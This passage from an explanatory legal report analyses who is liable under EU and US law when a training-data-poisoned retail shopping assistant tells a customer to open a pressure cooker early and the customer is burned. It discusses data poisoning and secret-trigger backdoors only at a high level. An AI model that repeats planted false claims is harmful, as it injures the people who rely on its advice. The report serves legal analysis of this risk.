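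The outcome will depend on how fully these declarations address attacks specific to AI. The general standards for the Cyber Resilience Act were also unfinished in the autumn of 2026. A list from CYS, the Cypriot standards body, shows two of them, on vocabulary and on managing product risks, in formal voting until 9 October. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so a provider that relied on it would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness, including the duty to be as resilient as possible to bad data that nobody planted.

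## Who is liable when a manipulated system causes harm

Regulators can order a company to secure its system, but they do not compensate the people the system injures. Those people have to sue somebody, and the person who planted the malicious data is often impossible to find.

Suppose that in 2027 a customer asks a retailer's new shopping assistant whether a pressure cooker can be opened as soon as the heat is off. The assistant replies that this model is safe to open immediately, but the manual tells users to wait until the pressure has fallen. The customer forces the lid, and steam burns both hands. Medical bills, lost wages and pain come to €40,000.

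Several hundred web pages make the same false claim about the cooker, on sites that someone registered under a stolen identity. A non-profit organisation collected the pages in a public dataset, a software company trained a language model on the dataset, and the retailer built its assistant on the model.

The customer could claim that one of these parties was at fault because it did not take reasonable care. The customer could also claim that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than it should have been, however careful its makers were. Either claim succeeds only if the fault or defect caused the burns.

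### When the new European rules apply

In the EU, the customer would rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "9 December", which left products released that day covered by neither the new directive nor the old one from 1985, until a correction in May 2026.

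An assistant released in 2025 stays under the old directive unless it later changes so much that it counts as a new product. Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can cause such a change. If product safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create or increase a hazard. Learning to give dangerous advice about pressure cookers increases a hazard, but a court might not accept that it alters the assistant's performance or purpose.

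Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress, including Spain and Greece, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany has since finished, publishing its law in the official gazette on 27 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

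A customer in a country that has missed the deadline for adopting the directive cannot sue the retailer under the directive itself, because a directive does not bind private companies until national law adopts it. The national courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the customer may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The burns plainly qualify, but much of the harm that manipulated systems can cause does not. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy as grounds for a claim, so the directive would not help someone who buys a noisy kettle on bad advice, a job applicant whom a poisoned screening program rejects, or an employee whose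 private data leaks through a flaw like EchoLeak. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its agent with the customer.

People with these other losses have to rely on national contract or fault rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

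### Whether a false answer is a defective product

The retailer's best argument is probably that a sentence, rather than software, harmed the customer. Recital 13 of the European Union directive excludes information and the content of media files and e-books from the definition of a product.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a similar case under the old directive in 2021. A columnist in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.

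The customer could reply that the newspaper only printed what a person had written, whereas the retailer's software generated the answer about the cooker. The same recital treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If every harmful sentence counted as mere information, a chatbot that produces only text could hardly ever be defective. The customer has the stronger argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it, and it would be weaker if the assistant had quoted a single web page word for word.

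The dispute might not arise if the cooker's manufacturer had supplied the assistant. Courts consider a product's instructions for use when they judge its safety, and the assistant's answer would arguably be part of them. The customer could then claim that the cooker was defective.

If the assistant counts as the relevant product, it is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public does not expect a shopping assistant to be right about everything, but questions about opening a pressure cooker are foreseeable in a shop that sells them, a wrong answer can cause serious burns, and the correct answer is in the manual. A warning under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes would not be enough, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

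Article 7 also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that matter for safety. The AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems does not help this customer, because it does not cover shopping assistants. A court could still find that an assistant which any stranger can teach to give dangerous advice is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The retailer's correction of the answer a week later would not by itself prove a defect, because under the directive a product is not defective solely because a better version exists.

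### The retailer's defences

Suppose the assistant gave the right answer when the retailer released it in January but learned the wrong one when the retailer retrained it in March. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for software that remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The retailer runs the assistant on its own servers and retrains it, so it would find it very hard to deny control.

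The retailer's liability is less clear if the assistant had only fetched the false pages to answer the question. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with someone else's service merely by making it technically possible, so the retailer could argue that the pages were not part of its product. But the program that selected and relied on those pages would still be the retailer's.

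A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter what the retailer's own engineers knew. Researchers have known about poisoning for decades, but the retailer might argue that nobody could have found this particular planted claim among billions of pages.

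Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. Manufacturers knew that bottles could crack, and the court held that being unable to detect the crack in a particular bottle was no defence. The same reasoning would count against the retailer here. The defence is also weak on the facts, because the false claim had no secret trigger and the retailer could have found it by asking the assistant about the cooker. The defence would be stronger if the harm came from a backdoor triggered only by a word the retailer didn't know.

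Countries may also drop this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products.

Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also helped to cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The anonymity of whoever wrote the pages therefore hardly affects the customer's claim against the retailer. The customer still has to show that the assistant was defective, which the attack alone does not prove.

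### Negligence and the stranger's act in the United States

If the accident happened in the United States, state law would govern the claim, and the customer would probably begin with negligence. The customer would have to show that the defendant owed a duty to take care and failed to do so, and that this failure caused damage. The duty covers only risks that a reasonable person would foresee.

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues were doubtful about liability claims over manipulated machine-learning systems. Courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on their products, and there was no industry standard for distinguishing careless machine-learning work from careful work. They gave the example of a drone that injures someone after an attack on its image recognition. The manufacturer might have taken the model from academic researchers, converted it with open-source software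 and run it on a commercial cloud service, so it would be hard to show which component had failed.

The risk of poisoning is much easier to foresee now. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported that by 2019 Microsoft required every engineering team building machine-learning systems to identify threats to those systems before release. The US government's standards institute has since published a detailed taxonomy of poisoning attacks, and the 250-document experiment attracted wide press coverage. A company that trains on public web text in 2027 could not credibly claim to be unaware of the risk.

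A foreseeable risk does not oblige a company to take every possible precaution. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947, under which a person is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose testing the assistant's answers about dangerous appliances costs $20,000 a year. Without the tests, there is a 10% chance each year of an injury costing $500,000, and the tests would prevent 90% of these injuries. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $45,000, so a reasonable retailer would run the tests. The same calculation would not justify a vote among 250 separately trained models if it cost $10 million. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but the comparison suggests that a negligence claim should rest on a cheap precaution that the retailer skipped.

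The retailer would argue that the stranger who wrote the pages broke the chain of causation. American courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when someone else's deliberate wrong comes between the carelessness and the injury, but usually not when that wrong is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline. If the retailer was at fault for leaving its assistant open to poisoning, the stranger's actions should not excuse it.

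By contrast, a federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), where a woman had died after taking a Tylenol capsule that an unknown person had filled with cyanide. The package already had three tamper-resistant features. A retailer with good records of its filtering and testing could make a similar argument. Its argument would be weaker in one respect, because the capsule was sound when it left the factory, while the false claim about the cooker got into the model during training.

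### The Guess case

The clothing company Guess is a useful comparison because it failed to deal with a known weakness in its software. Its website was open to SQL injection, and in February 2002 a visitor used it to read customers' credit card numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the weakness was well known and that simple, cheap measures would have prevented the attack. Guess settled in 2003 without admitting a violation and agreed to set up a security programme with regular independent audits.

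A company that trains on strangers' text without basic precautions is arguably ignoring a known weakness, like a company that left itself open to SQL injection in 2002. The analogy fits measures such as limiting how much each account can contribute, but it is a poor fit for poisoning in general, because programmers had a reliable fix for SQL injection in 2002 and nobody has one for poisoning today.

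The legal basis also differs. The FTC accused Guess of deceiving its customers because it had promised to encrypt their stored data. A retailer that advertised its assistant's safety advice as "verified" might be in a similar position, but one that promised nothing would not. However, in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat careless security as an unfair practice. Neither case would entitle the customer to compensation for the burns, since private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act and the Guess settlement is not a precedent. The customer's lawyer could cite *Guess* only as evidence of what regulators have long expected of companies.

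### American product liability and judgments on AI answers

The customer could also bring a product liability claim in the United States, but would face the same dispute as in Europe over whether information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

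A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the distinction. Under this distinction, the burned customer would do better to claim that the retailer designed an assistant with no check against product manuals, because a complaint about the wording of one answer would probably fail.

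The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not proved negligence. Unlike the customer, who believed the assistant and was hurt, the journalist quickly established that the claim was false. Warnings may still help an American retailer more than a European one.

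In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own. This supports the view that a company is responsible for its system's output, regardless of the source, but the ruling was an interim order about reputation and did not award damages for an injury.

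An American retailer may have another defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. The retailer could argue that the false claim came from the unknown author. That argument would be persuasive if the assistant had displayed the author's page, but it is less so here because the model generated a new sentence. Courts have not settled how the law applies to generated text.

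As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a judgment anywhere on a physical injury caused by a poisoned model.

### How the loss is divided

| Party | Under the EU directive | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the pages | Not a manufacturer, but may be liable under national law | May be liable |
| Compiler of the dataset | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
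| Model company | Liable if its model was a defective component | Negligence possible, product claim uncertain |
| Retailer | Liable as the assistant's manufacturer | The most likely defendant |
| Customer | May receive less if careless | The same in most states |

The dataset's compiler published text, which the directive does not regard as a product. The directive defines a component broadly, so the customer could argue that the dataset was an intangible component of the model, but that would stretch the definition a long way. An American court might well find that an organisation that archives the web owes no duty to someone who later opens a pressure cooker.

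The model company's liability depends partly on how it supplies the model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the exemption applied, a retailer that built a commercial product on the model, for example by fine-tuning a downloaded copy, would still be liable for the model's defects.

A retailer that uses another firm's assistant counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the assistant. If it offers the assistant under the supplier's name, it might count only as a distributor. A distributor is liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. In Januschewsky's view, merely using AI inside a business does not make anyone a manufacturer, so an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT is liable for mistakes in them under the ordinary rules.

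The customer ignored the manual and forced the lid, so a court may reduce the award. If it set the customer's share at 25%, €30,000 would remain. The customer could claim all of it from either the retailer or the model company, and whichever paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. If a court assigned 40% of the €30,000 to the model company, it would pay €12,000 and the retailer €18,000.

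Under the directive, contracts can change how the retailer and the model company split the compensation, but not how much the customer receives, because the directive forbids any contract term that limits liability towards the injured person. If the model company had validly capped its liability to the retailer at €5,000, the retailer would bear €25,000 of the customer's €30,000. The directive also expressly allows a small software firm to agree that the manufacturer using its component will not seek repayment. The retailer therefore carries the risk that its supplier has a favourable contract or no money. In the United States, the retailer's terms of use could affect the customer directly, for example by requiring arbitration instead of a court case.

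### What the customer could prove

The injury is easy to prove from medical records. A saved chat would show what the assistant said. If the customer asked about the lid at 18:02 and called an ambulance at 18:05, few judges would doubt that the advice led to the burns. Without a saved chat, the customer would need the retailer's copy.

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The customer should ask for the conversation, the model version that produced the answer, the retailer's safety tests and any earlier complaints. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the retailer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the retailer does not comply, the court must presume the assistant was defective. But the duty covers only evidence the defendant still has.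 The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which is a reason to sue the model company along with the retailer.

An expert with access to the old version of the model could ask it the same question many times to show that the dangerous answer was not a fluke. A ruling for another customer might also help, because all the assistant's users used the same model weights. Courts may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective.

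If the technical evidence still makes the case too difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the customer shows that they are likely. The customer does not have to explain how the model works. The retailer can try to disprove what the court presumes. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make these presumptions easier to obtain, though it is uncertain whether the directive permits that.

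The customer probably could not prove that the several hundred pages caused the answer, because tracing a model's output to its training data is still unreliable. The customer probably could not prove who wrote them either. In Europe the claim should still be able to succeed, since the customer has to prove only that the defect caused the burns, not that the pages caused the defect. The three-year limit for bringing a claim starts when the customer knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so the customer has no reason to wait for someone to identify the author.

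The pages can matter more in an American negligence claim, depending on what the customer accuses the retailer of. If the customer accuses the retailer of failing to filter out poisoned text, the customer must show that the text caused the answer and that a reasonable filter would have blocked the text. If the customer accuses the retailer of never testing what its assistant told people about pressure cookers, the customer needs to show only that a reasonable test would have exposed the dangerous answer, wherever the model learned it.
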